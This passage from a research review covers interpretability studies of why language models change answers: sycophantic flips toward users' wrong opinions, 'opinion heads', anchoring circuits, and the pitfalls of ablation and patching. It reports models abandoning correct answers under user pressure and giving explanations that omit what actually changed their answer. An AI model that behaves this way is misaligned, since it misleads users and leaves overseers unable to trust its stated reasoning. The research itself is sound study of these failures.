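Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported thrashing in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. Thrashing affected variable names in code as well as answers, so wrong answer keys can't be the only cause. Anthropic now suggests that the model may have memorised sequences of text more generally. The model usually recovered and gave the correct output, but occasionally it returned an empty output instead.

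Anthropic's analysis of thrashing in Mythos Preview used representations of emotion concepts instead of an attribution graph, averaging their activity over 40 examples. Representations of negative emotions such as stubbornness and outrage rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when it recovered. Representations of calm and contentment did the opposite. An average over examples can't show whether these representations helped the model notice the error, kept it stuck, or just reflected the angry text it was writing.

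### The missing broad graph

No published attribution graph of a revised answer appears to report broad attribution with no dominant path. The closest case is in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies language model failures on realistic benchmarks. One of its graphs traces a wrong answer to a problem from the MATH benchmark. The model's preference for the wrong token came overwhelmingly from internal biases, above all from the marker that begins every text, and very little from the reasoning in the prompt.

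The content of the working received little credit in both this graph and the one for "Wait". But this is not a case of revision, because the model made an error and did not correct it. The graph is also not broad, because so much of the credit goes to one token. That token is identical in every prompt, so it can't by itself explain why the model chose this particular wrong answer. The explanation must lie in how later computation used the token, or in something the attribution method left out.

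The evidence that answer revision has no dominant internal path is weaker than a graph of such a revision would provide. The best support is that Ward and colleagues found that one direction explains only part of backtracking, and Hu and colleagues linked thousands of features to hesitation. These findings concern the decision to pause or change course, and don't measure how much each internal path contributed when a model replaced one answer with another. The only graph that involves a model switching between answers is the one for Opus 4.6, and it led to a specific feature.

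## Component studies of answers changed under outside pressure

When a model changes its answer after a user's message, researchers can run the same question with and without the message and use activation patching to see which components restore the original answer. This makes the change easier to study than an unprompted "Wait", which has no obvious second prompt for comparison.

### How readily models give way

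Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, instructed seven models to write arguments for wrong options in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Each model then answered the question in a fresh session. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of the arguments and asked again. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, while Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. Varying the argument's length from one sentence to ten changed the share of correct answers a model abandoned by at most 10.5 percentage points.

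All seven models also flipped more often when the researchers added a note saying that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session. The flip rate rose by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 in Qwen3.5-4B. The argument was the same with and without the note, so its content can't fully explain the flips. The experiment covers only changes from right to wrong, so a low flip rate could reflect good judgement or a general reluctance to change.

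A model's written reasoning may not show why its answer changed. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models documents that contradicted known facts. One prompt presented the document after the model's earlier answer, and another told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers under these two prompts. The similarity between the two pieces of reasoning, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.784 after phrases such as "the document says" were removed. It was 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim that Tsutomu Seki was a politician under one prompt and rejected it under the other, but both times it recited the same facts about his work as an astronomer and guitar teacher.

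Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because both texts describe the same person and the measure may barely register a "not". GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed reliably with its answer, though no model had more than 13 pairs. The flips also came from two separate prompts, so they don't show a model changing its answer within one conversation. Even so, the similarity is another reason to use a metric that isolates the choice between answers.

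### Four heads that carry an opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that searched for sheaves, isolated that choice in three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it. Sycophantic agreement means dropping a correct answer to agree with the user. The researchers kept only science, medicine and engineering questions that a model answered correctly when given the question alone but got wrong after the user wrote, for instance, "I believe the answer is (B)". If several wrong options changed the answer, they used the one with the strongest effect.

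A model that switches its answer from D to B must register the user's opinion and then retrieve an answer to output. To separate these steps, the researchers added a prompt with no opinion in which they swapped the labels of two options, so that the correct answer moved from D to B. The model's output again changed to B, this time because B was correct. Components that matter for both changes probably retrieve answers, while those that matter only when the prompt includes an opinion probably carry that opinion.

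They scored each patch by how far it restored the original answer:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. If $\Delta$ is 4 on the plain prompt, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

In Llama, patching the residual stream at the last token had almost no effect on the label-swapped prompt before layer 17. On the prompt with an opinion, it began to restore the original answer around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

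The same division appeared among individual attention heads. Heads in later layers had similar effects on both prompts (a correlation of 0.85), but a few earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Chen and colleagues call these "opinion heads". When they replaced the outputs of four of Llama's 1,024 heads with values from the plain prompt, at the last token only, the model's agreement with the user fell from 100% of questions to 13.5%. The signal was less concentrated in the other models, where replacing ten heads reduced agreement to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. Replacing twenty of Gemma's 672 heads reduced it to 13.1%.

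This is strong evidence against the claim that changed answers cannot be localised. The agreement rate records only whether the model agreed, but the logit differences suggest that these heads did more than push nearly balanced answers over the threshold. In a slightly reworded version of the experiment, the ten strongest early heads in Llama restored an average of 0.116 of the shift each when patched alone. If the roughly 540 heads in those layers had shared the shift equally, each would have restored about 0.002.

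Deleting a head is cruder than patching it, because the head may also have other functions. Chen and colleagues found that setting a single opinion head to zero raised Llama's accuracy under pressure by up to 44 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on plain questions by at most 6. In Mistral and Gemma, the largest gains were 16 and 18 points, with similar losses on plain questions.

A behaviour can depend on a few heads and still have a broad attribution graph. One head can pass on contributions from many features, and patching its output replaces all of them at once. The four heads might therefore correspond to hundreds of small edges between features. The experiment shows which heads carry the opinion, but it does not identify all the computation that produces the signal they carry.

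The researchers also tested what the heads carry by copying their outputs from one question into an unrelated one. Copying the outputs of answer retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely. Copying those of opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect. Opinion heads seem to carry a reference, something like "the option the user named", which later layers have to look up in the prompt.

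Most of this mechanism was already present before Llama learned to follow instructions. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were also among the ten strongest in the base model, but the instruction-tuned model's top ten had more than twice the effect that the same heads had in the base model. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. Later training appears to have made more use of something the model already had, as with the base-model signals that precede backtracking.

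Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the most compact result, also changed its answers most often in the experiments by Nikeghbal and colleagues. A one-line opinion was much less effective than a written argument. The opinion changed only 32.8% of the answers that Llama knew, even though Chen and colleagues tried all three wrong options and counted a question if any of them worked. They did not test a detailed argument, which may involve other components.

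### Named answers and bare challenges

To test whether the opinion heads respond to more than the letter of an option, Chen and colleagues repeated the patching in Llama with other kinds of prompt and compared the early heads' effects with those in the original experiment.

| Form of pressure | Correlation with original effects | Top ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer named, no multiple-choice options | 0.85 | 8 |
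| Wrong answer named after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
| Wrong answer described in other words | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?", with no answer proposed | 0.27 | 4 |

In the second row's experiment, the model gave a correct answer, the user objected and proposed another, and the model switched, so this is answer revision in the full sense. The attention heads involved largely matched those involved when the user stated an opinion at the outset. In the third row, the user might describe hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it. This description shares no words with the answer, so the heads cannot simply be copying a token.

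The model used a different set of heads when the user challenged its answer without suggesting another. Some heads that had worked against agreement when the user named an answer now contributed to the change. Simple classifiers could read the original correct answer from several of these heads after the challenge. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. This conclusion fits the patching results, but being able to read an answer from a head doesn't show what the head does with it. A more direct test would measure whether each head's output lowers the correct answer's logit.

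The two top-ten lists share four heads. Unrelated lists would share about 0.2 on average, so the overlap suggests some shared machinery. Mistral showed a similar pattern, but Gemma changed its answer so rarely after a bare challenge that it yielded only 12 usable examples.

Pooling the two kinds of challenge would make revision look less localised than it is. Two lists of ten heads with four in common contain 16 different heads, even though revision under each kind of challenge relies mainly on a smaller set. Researchers should therefore measure breadth separately for each kind before combining the results.

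### The pull of an irrelevant number

An irrelevant number in a prompt can influence a model's answer even when the user expresses no opinion about the answer. Owusu and colleagues studied this effect, called anchoring, using 100 estimation questions with nine options each. They began each prompt with a sentence about a slot machine showing a low or high number, and replaced the number with a string of Xs in the control prompt. They ranked the model's edges by integrated gradients. To test a circuit, they kept its edges at their control values, gave everything else its value from the anchored prompt, and measured how much of the difference between the two prompts the circuit recovered.

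The top 5% of edges recovered at least two-thirds of the difference in seven of the eight combinations of model and anchor. The exception was the instruction-tuned Llama with a low anchor, where they recovered 41%. Random edges recovered almost nothing, so the anchor's effect is localised to some extent. But 5% is a large circuit. It would be about 1,600 edges even in GPT-2 small, which is much smaller than these models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

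The study also shows that two circuits can share many edges without being interchangeable. Circuits for low and high anchors in the same model shared 66–71% of their edges, and circuits for the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared 64–66%. Despite the similar overlap, the circuits did not transfer equally well. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the model's own low-anchor circuit recovered 92% of the difference and its high-anchor circuit recovered 99%. The circuit from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%, so the edges that differed evidently mattered a great deal.

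Some circuits recovered more than 100% of the difference. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, for example, the high-anchor circuit recovered 174% of the difference for low anchors. The researchers cap such values at 100% when they average across circuits or circuit sizes, so an overshoot counts as a perfect match. Circuits that overshoot may omit edges that normally oppose the effect.

### What a comparison of two answers can miss

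The opinion and anchoring experiments both measure the difference between two fixed answers, one right and one wrong. This makes scores comparable across questions and helps reveal a small set of components that affect the choice, but the result applies only to those two answers.

Suppose the logits for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are 5, 3 and 4. After a user suggests Sydney, they become 3, 1 and 4. The model has changed its answer from Canberra to Melbourne, but the difference between the Canberra and Sydney logits is 2 both times. Attribution based on that difference would show no net effect.

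Owusu and colleagues checked their metric against the change in the model's average estimate across all nine options. The correlation ranged from 0.75 for the base Llama model with high anchors to 0.18 for its instruction-tuned version. A circuit that reproduces the metric in the instruction-tuned model may reveal little about how strongly the anchor moved that model's estimate. Anchoring can also shift the logits without changing the final answer.

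Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of a third answer by keeping questions on which the user's suggestion overtook the correct answer. When the user challenges an answer without suggesting another, a researcher has to wait for the new answer before choosing the pair of answers to compare. Chen and colleagues also ended their main prompts with "I believe the answer is (", which made the next token the letter of an option. This isolates the choice of answer, so components other than the four heads could still produce a pause or an admission of error.

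### Yielding to pressure and accepting evidence

A model is often right to change its answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a correct answer without new information from the user, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. To apply pressure, they used the message "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?", where X was wrong. As evidence, they provided a short reference note supporting the right answer.

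Average yielding ranged from 17.1% in Qwen3-8B to 73.6% in Llama-3.2-3B, while average updating ranged from 53.7% to 64.1%. Presenting the same note as the user's own view lowered updating by 7 to 15 points. Together with the effect of self-attribution in *Who Flips?*, this suggests that models respond to the source of a claim as well as its content.

Ma and colleagues used attribution patching to find the components involved. Their metric was the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a fixed wrong answer. They ranked MLP neurons and attention heads separately, once for pressure and once for evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the two rankings shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of their top 50 heads, depending on the model. Across all four sets of questions, the top 50 neurons overlapped by 38–90%, compared with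 less than 0.03% expected by chance.

The neurons the researchers selected do affect the behaviour. On PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, they copied the activations of these 5,000 neurons from a run with feedback into a run without it. This reproduced 63–85% of the change in the metric, while random sets of neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons make up only 1–2% of the total, which is further evidence of localisation, though the set is much less compact than four heads.

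Ma and colleagues conclude that yielding and updating appear to rely on shared internal machinery. But the overlap could arise even if different components assess the feedback in each case. Both behaviours end with the model outputting an answer, so components that retrieve answers should appear on both lists. On TruthfulQA, the final layer contained the most selected neurons in three of the four models. Neurons in that layer can affect the output only by changing the logits directly, so they are poor candidates for a shared mechanism that assesses the user's message. The ranking also ignores the sign of each neuron's effect, so a neuron that lowers the metric by 2 under pressure and raises it by 2 after evidence has the same rank on both lists.

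The comparison has another weakness. The researchers measured both behaviours against a run with no second message, so anything that responds to receiving a message could appear in both. This shared response could also affect the directions they calculated by averaging how each kind of feedback changed the residual stream. The directions for pressure and evidence had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 on TruthfulQA. If pressure moved the model by (4, 2) and evidence moved it by (4, −2), where the first number is the response to any message and the second is specific to the kind of feedback, the specific parts would be exact opposites, but the cosine similarity would still be (16 − 4)/20, or 0.6. A neutral second message would be a better baseline, since subtracting its effect would remove the common part.

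The label "yielding" also doesn't quite fit the scores, which are averages over every question the model first answered correctly, including those on which it then resisted the pressure. Qwen3-8B yielded on 17.1% of these questions on average, so most of its data comes from cases where it didn't give in. Finally, the pressure message named a wrong answer. Given the results for Llama and Mistral, a bare "Are you sure?" would probably involve different heads, which might overlap less with those involved in responding to evidence.

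### Blocking bad revisions without blocking good ones

If yielding and updating depended on exactly the same components, any intervention that reduced one would probably reduce the other. Ma and colleagues often found this trade-off when they trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure lowered yielding by 33 points but also lowered updating by about 50. Training it to accept evidence on algebra problems raised updating in response to the reference note by 15 points and yielding by 12.

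However, when the researchers trained on both goals together, they avoided the trade-off and improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. On PopQA, Llama's yielding fell by 47 points, while its updating rose by 14 points when given a reference note and by 20 when the same note was presented as the user's view. A model can therefore learn to treat the two kinds of feedback differently even if it processes them with many of the same components.

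The amount of overlap also poorly predicts how hard the two behaviours are to separate across models. Gemma had the largest overlap between its lists of 50 neurons on all four question sets, but joint training improved both behaviours on three. Qwen had the smallest overlap on three sets, and joint training improved both behaviours on only one. Qwen had less room to improve because it rarely yielded before training, but these results still don't support a simple link between overlap and trade-offs.

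Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the behaviours by steering. They removed from each direction the part that pointed along the other:

$$v_y^{\perp} = v_y - \frac{v_y \cdot v_u}{\lVert v_u \rVert^2}\, v_u$$

where $v_y$ is the direction for yielding and $v_u$ is the direction for updating. In the example above, this changes (4, 2) to (1.6, 3.2), so the specific part becomes larger than the common one. The number of steering setups that raised updating without increasing yielding went from 5 to 10 out of 36. This is weak evidence, because the test set had only 120 questions. In the best result for Llama-3.1-8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points and the two measures of updating rose by 4.5 and 1.5, which amounts to about five, three and one question.

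The opinion heads look like a more precise target, since removing them reduces agreement with wrong opinions and barely lowers accuracy on plain questions. But Chen and colleagues tested only wrong opinions. If the heads carry a reference to whatever answer the user names, they should also carry correct suggestions, and deleting them would stop users from correcting the model's mistakes. Researchers could check this by taking questions the model gets wrong, having the user name the right answer, and deleting the same heads. Repeating the test with a reference note in place of the opinion would show whether evidence influences the answer through a different path.

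## Ablation and patching tests of spread-out computation

Interventions test whether the original model behaves as an attribution graph suggests, but they can also mislead. Removing a unit may change nothing even if it contributed much to the answer, because the model would have reached the same answer without it. When attribution is spread across many units, a long series of ablations with no effect can seem to prove that none of them matters.

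### Two units and three rules

Suppose units A and B and the output are all 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. At least three rules fit these values. Either unit may be enough to produce the output, both may be needed, or each may supply half of it. The table gives the output after each intervention.

| Rule | Remove A from the clean run | Remove A and B from the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
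|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each unit supplies half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these rules OR, AND and ADDER gates. It proves that corrupting a clean run finds every unit of an AND or ADDER gate but not of an OR gate, and that restoring clean values finds every unit of an OR or ADDER gate but not of an AND gate. Most methods for finding circuits rely on corruption, so they tend to miss parallel computation.

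How much these tests miss depends on the search. If ten units could each produce the output alone, ablating them one at a time would show no effect. A search that removes units cumulatively, leaving out each one whose removal doesn't change the output, would discard nine and keep the tenth. The resulting one-unit circuit would give no sign that the other nine could do the same job, and testing in a different order could leave a different unit.

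Using both kinds of intervention helps separate the three kinds of gate, as *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) does with one circuit built by corruption and another by restoration. Another useful check is to compare the losses from removing each unit separately with the loss from removing both together. The joint loss is 1 in all three cases, but the separate losses add up to 0 if either unit is enough, 2 if both are needed, and 1 if each supplies half.

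### Self-repair

In this example, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. But in language models, later parts often change what they do after an ablation and make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. The backup heads in GPT-2 small were an early case. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found the same behaviour in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B.

Researchers measured each layer's direct and total effects on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit moves when they ablate the layer, replacing its output with its output on another prompt, and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be at least as large because an ablation can also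 disrupt later layers.

McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two responses. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly contributed 10 to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 3.

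Of the attention and MLP responses to ablation, only the attention response resembles a backup. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to a logit and a later MLP reacts by subtracting 7. Removing the attention layer also removes the MLP's reaction, so the logit falls by only 3, even though no other component has replaced the attention layer's contribution. A small ablation effect therefore does not by itself show that the model has a second route to the answer.

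Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to general text of the kind used in training. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

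Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Self-repair also occurred for heads in the last layer of models that run attention and the MLP in parallel, where no later component can compensate.

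The explanation in that case is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which gives a smaller divisor $S'$ and enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. This part of self-repair is a side effect of the ablation and is not evidence for or against redundancy in the model. Researchers can prevent it by holding the divisor fixed.

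Much of the remaining compensation came from small sets of neurons that had been opposing the head, and these sets changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens with the most compensation. Averaging over prompts would therefore make the compensation look spread across more neurons than it was on any single prompt.

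Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair should not greatly harm the search for circuits, because the most important components will still stand out. This argument does not hold when attribution is spread across many components, because uneven repair could reorder the whole ranking. Errors in gradient-based scores raise the same problem.

### Layers that reverse each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* an effect related to self-repair that occurs without any damage to the model. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. If layers only added new information or reinforced what was there, the cosine similarity between their outputs should be zero or positive. In five of the seven model families they examined, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, it averaged about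 −0.2 for neighbouring layers, which means that each layer partly undid the one before it. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect.

Models learn this behaviour in training. It was absent in OLMo 7B, a fully open model, after 5% of pretraining and had begun to appear after 21%. To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's output up or down before passing it on. The next layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the strength of that output. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing vector.

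Ablating a layer can understate its contribution when a later layer compensates. Suppose a layer writes an amount $a$ in some direction and the next layer adds $6 - 0.8a$ in the same direction. Normally $a$ is 10, so the next layer adds −2 and the total is 8. Removing the first layer's output makes the next layer add 6, so the total falls by only 2, even though the first layer had contributed 10.

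The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer would respond to a small addition in each of the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. The responses formed two clusters, with the layer either cancelling the addition almost completely or increasing it by about half. They suggest, but did not test, that a layer writes several possible features and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context.

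Such reversals can also make a graph look broad, because a measure based on absolute contributions counts both a feature's contribution and the one that cancels it. A cross-layer transcoder may avoid some of this, since one feature can write to both layers. Layer correction happens on nearly every token, even in text with nothing to revise, so it does not indicate that a model has detected a mistake in its answer.

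Removing a layer completely puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and Patrawala and colleagues caution that the compensation they saw in this case may have a separate cause. Their results for moderate scaling are better evidence about ordinary runs.

### Several routes to one fact

Compensation makes redundancy hard to establish by ablation alone. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looks for redundancy more directly, by testing which layers are enough for a model to recall a fact. The study used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each with 2,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" (answer: "German").

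They intervened only at the tokens of the name. First they looked for the layer where the model has finished processing the name. They copied the name's vector from one layer into all later layers, so that no further processing could change it, and checked whether the model still answered "German". They took the earliest layer where it did as the end of the path.

They then used a second prompt, about Bill Gates and with the answer "English", to find which earlier layers were needed. The procedure passes the name's initial vector straight to a later layer. The skipped layers receive the vectors for Bill Gates, so anything that other tokens read from them points to the wrong answer. The search tries the longest jump first. In the paper's illustration, a jump to layer 5 produces "English" and fails, but a jump to layer 4 produces "German". The search keeps layer 4 and looks for the longest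 jump from there, which leads to layer 8. It repeats this until the name needs no more processing.

The researchers ran the search again to find an alternative path and let it jump past the layer where the first path had ended. The table gives the results. Layers are numbered from 0, and the initial vector counts as a step.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
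| Average steps in the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average last layer of the first path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average steps in the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the second path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The search returns at most one alternative path per prompt, so Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of each prompt's first path to the end of its second. At least one of these combinations worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, with an average of 2.75 working combinations per prompt in Llama and 4.13 in Qwen. They consider their counts a lower limit, because a search that always takes the longest jump can miss other routes.

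This is good evidence that no single layer holds a typical fact, since most paths need several layers. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, where two-thirds of the first paths used every layer up to the path's end. The alternative paths skip many more layers in both models.

The evidence for redundancy has two weaknesses. A second path counts as different if it is not identical to the first, so the two may share many layers. A path also counts as successful whenever the right word ranks first, even if it barely favours "German" over "English" and does not fully restore the model's confidence. This loose criterion allows many paths to count, as it did for the hundred small contributions. Requiring a path to restore most of the original logit difference would be a stricter test.

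The paths are also less like simple chains than the term suggests. Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers only the final vector of a path and replaced the name's earlier vectors with those for Bill Gates. Llama then failed on 44.5% of first paths and Qwen on 56.1%, and both failed on about 77% of second paths. Other tokens evidently read the name at several stages, so removing one stage can break a path even if its final vector is correct.

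The location of the second path depends partly on the method. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the name's most recent vector instead of the one for Bill Gates, the average number of steps hardly changed, but the second path in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. They also say it is unclear whether the models use the deeper routes in a normal run. Their experiments show that these layers can recall the fact if the usual processing is bypassed, but not that the model used several routes when it gave its answer.

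### When a behaviour only looks localised

Patching can also make a behaviour look more concentrated than it is. Some components matter for producing almost any text, so disturbing them will change almost any metric. They may rank at the top even if they have nothing to do with the behaviour being studied.

Eftekharizadeh (2026) designed controls for this problem in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of how models explain answers influenced by an outside opinion. The prompts were multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain the answer, the models rarely mentioned the expert. The study examined whether the opinion still affected the computation behind the explanation.

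For component attribution, the control is a random set with the same number and kinds of components as the selected set, drawn from the same layers. In an earlier experiment on how such a cue changes the answer itself, the top 24 of 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as the matched random sets. The random sets must therefore have recovered about 32% on average, so reporting only the 91% would overstate how much the 24 components differ from others.

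On the explanation, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much as random sets, which again looked like localisation. Eftekharizadeh then applied a power test, which checks whether a measurement is sensitive enough to support a conclusion. On a separate set of questions, the effect had to be at least twice its standard deviation, and the top components had to recover at least twice as much as random ones. The readout failed both requirements, with ratios of 0.57 and 1.85.

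A ratio close to 1 can mean that many components contribute to the computation or that the effect is too small to measure, so this failure does not show that the computation is broad. Eftekharizadeh's rule is to call such a result "not established", and the same rule should apply when someone takes a failed search for a small circuit as evidence that none exists.

The choice of output to measure can produce the same ambiguity even when a concentrated effect exists. Eftekharizadeh's 24 components had recovered 2.85 times as much as random sets when scored at one token. When Eftekharizadeh instead summed the score over the full sequence, the ratio for the same components fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the whole effect.

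To see how this can happen, suppose one component shifts the score of the decisive token by 2 and does nothing else, while another shifts the score of every one of 40 tokens by 0.05. The first component has 40 times the effect of the second at the decisive token, but both have a total effect of 2 over all 40 tokens. In the same way, a score for a whole retraction could hide a component that controls the verdict. The experiment used only 35 questions and one small model.

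Patching values from one run into another needs a different control. When Eftekharizadeh copied component states from the answering run into the explaining run, the readout moved by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's choice. Copying states from a run in which the expert had chosen another option moved it by 0.189. The effect therefore hardly depended on the expert's choice, and the study traced it to a mismatch in token positions. Once the mismatch was corrected, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022).

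Even a matched random direction may be too weak a control. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predicted the expert's choice with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Removing them changed the explanation readout slightly but reliably more than removing random directions with similar statistical properties. However, removing directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the change, so most of the apparent effect came from the fitting procedure rather than from information about the expert's choice.

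### Testing a claim of broad causation

To test whether hundreds of units jointly cause a retraction, researchers need to ablate whole groups of them. They could rank the units on one set of prompts, then remove the top 1, 10, 100 and so on together on another set, recording a continuous metric at the token where the model gives its verdict.

The shape of the resulting curve helps distinguish the explanations. If one path dominates, most of the effect should disappear after the first few units are removed. If many units each add a little, the effect should decline roughly in proportion to the credit removed, and removing either of two groups with equal total credit should reduce it equally, even if the groups share no units. If there are parallel copies, the effect should survive until almost all of them are removed. Restoring groups of the same sizes in a corrupted run is a useful second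 test, because restoring one copy should recover the output, while restoring one small contribution should recover very little.

Each selected group needs random groups for comparison, matched by layer, by type of unit and by how much the units matter for unrelated text. The groups should also change the residual stream by a similar amount, and matching the number of units doesn't guarantee this. One hundred changes of length 1 add up to a change of length 10 if they are all at right angles, but 100 if they all point the same way. Units chosen because they push towards the same output are likely to be more closely aligned than random ones, so removing them may do more damage because the total change is larger. Eftekharizadeh met this problem in Llama-3.2-1B. The cue direction passed the main test on one measure, but the changes made along it were about 3 times as large as those made with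 one control and 12 times as large as those made with the other.

Because of self-repair, researchers should run every group ablation twice, once with later components free to respond and once with them fixed at their original values. The difference shows how much the rest of the model compensates. A third run that fixes only the normalisation divisor would show how much of that compensation comes from the divisor. If a later component compensates, researchers can add it to the group and repeat the ablation. McGrath and colleagues called for studies that ablate several components because their single ablations couldn't show whether a compensating layer replaced only the lost logit or also the features that other layers needed.

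Finally, the method should be able to find a small mechanism when there is one. The best check is a known case with an effect of similar size. For studies of changed answers, this could be the four opinion heads in Llama. If a search can't find those heads, its failure to find a small mechanism for a retraction is very weak evidence that none exists.

Hu and colleagues came closest to this design in their work on answer revision, when they removed whole groups of hesitation features and used random features as a control. Removing the same 5,623 features in steps would help show how many of them account for most of the effect.

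## Repeated circuit searches and the choice of units

The two sheaves for the Mary and John task had little in common partly because the second search penalised the reuse of edges. Researchers normally run a standard search without this penalty, using one set of prompts, one scoring method and one kind of unit, and report the result. If many units have similar scores, small changes in any of these choices could change which ones the search keeps.

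### Consistency within a task and specificity between tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. For each task, they scored a model's units on each of 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits.

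A circuit is consistent if the same units recur from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani measured this as the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. A circuit is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. Li and Subramani ran every test on coarse circuits, made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, and again on circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, integrated gradients (IG) and relevance propagation (RP).

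| Measure | Coarse, IG | Coarse, RP | Neurons, IG | Neurons, RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean) | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's circuit instead of a random set of the same size, as a fraction of normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by ablating a task's circuit minus the average loss from ablating other tasks' circuits. Coarse circuits were consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent.

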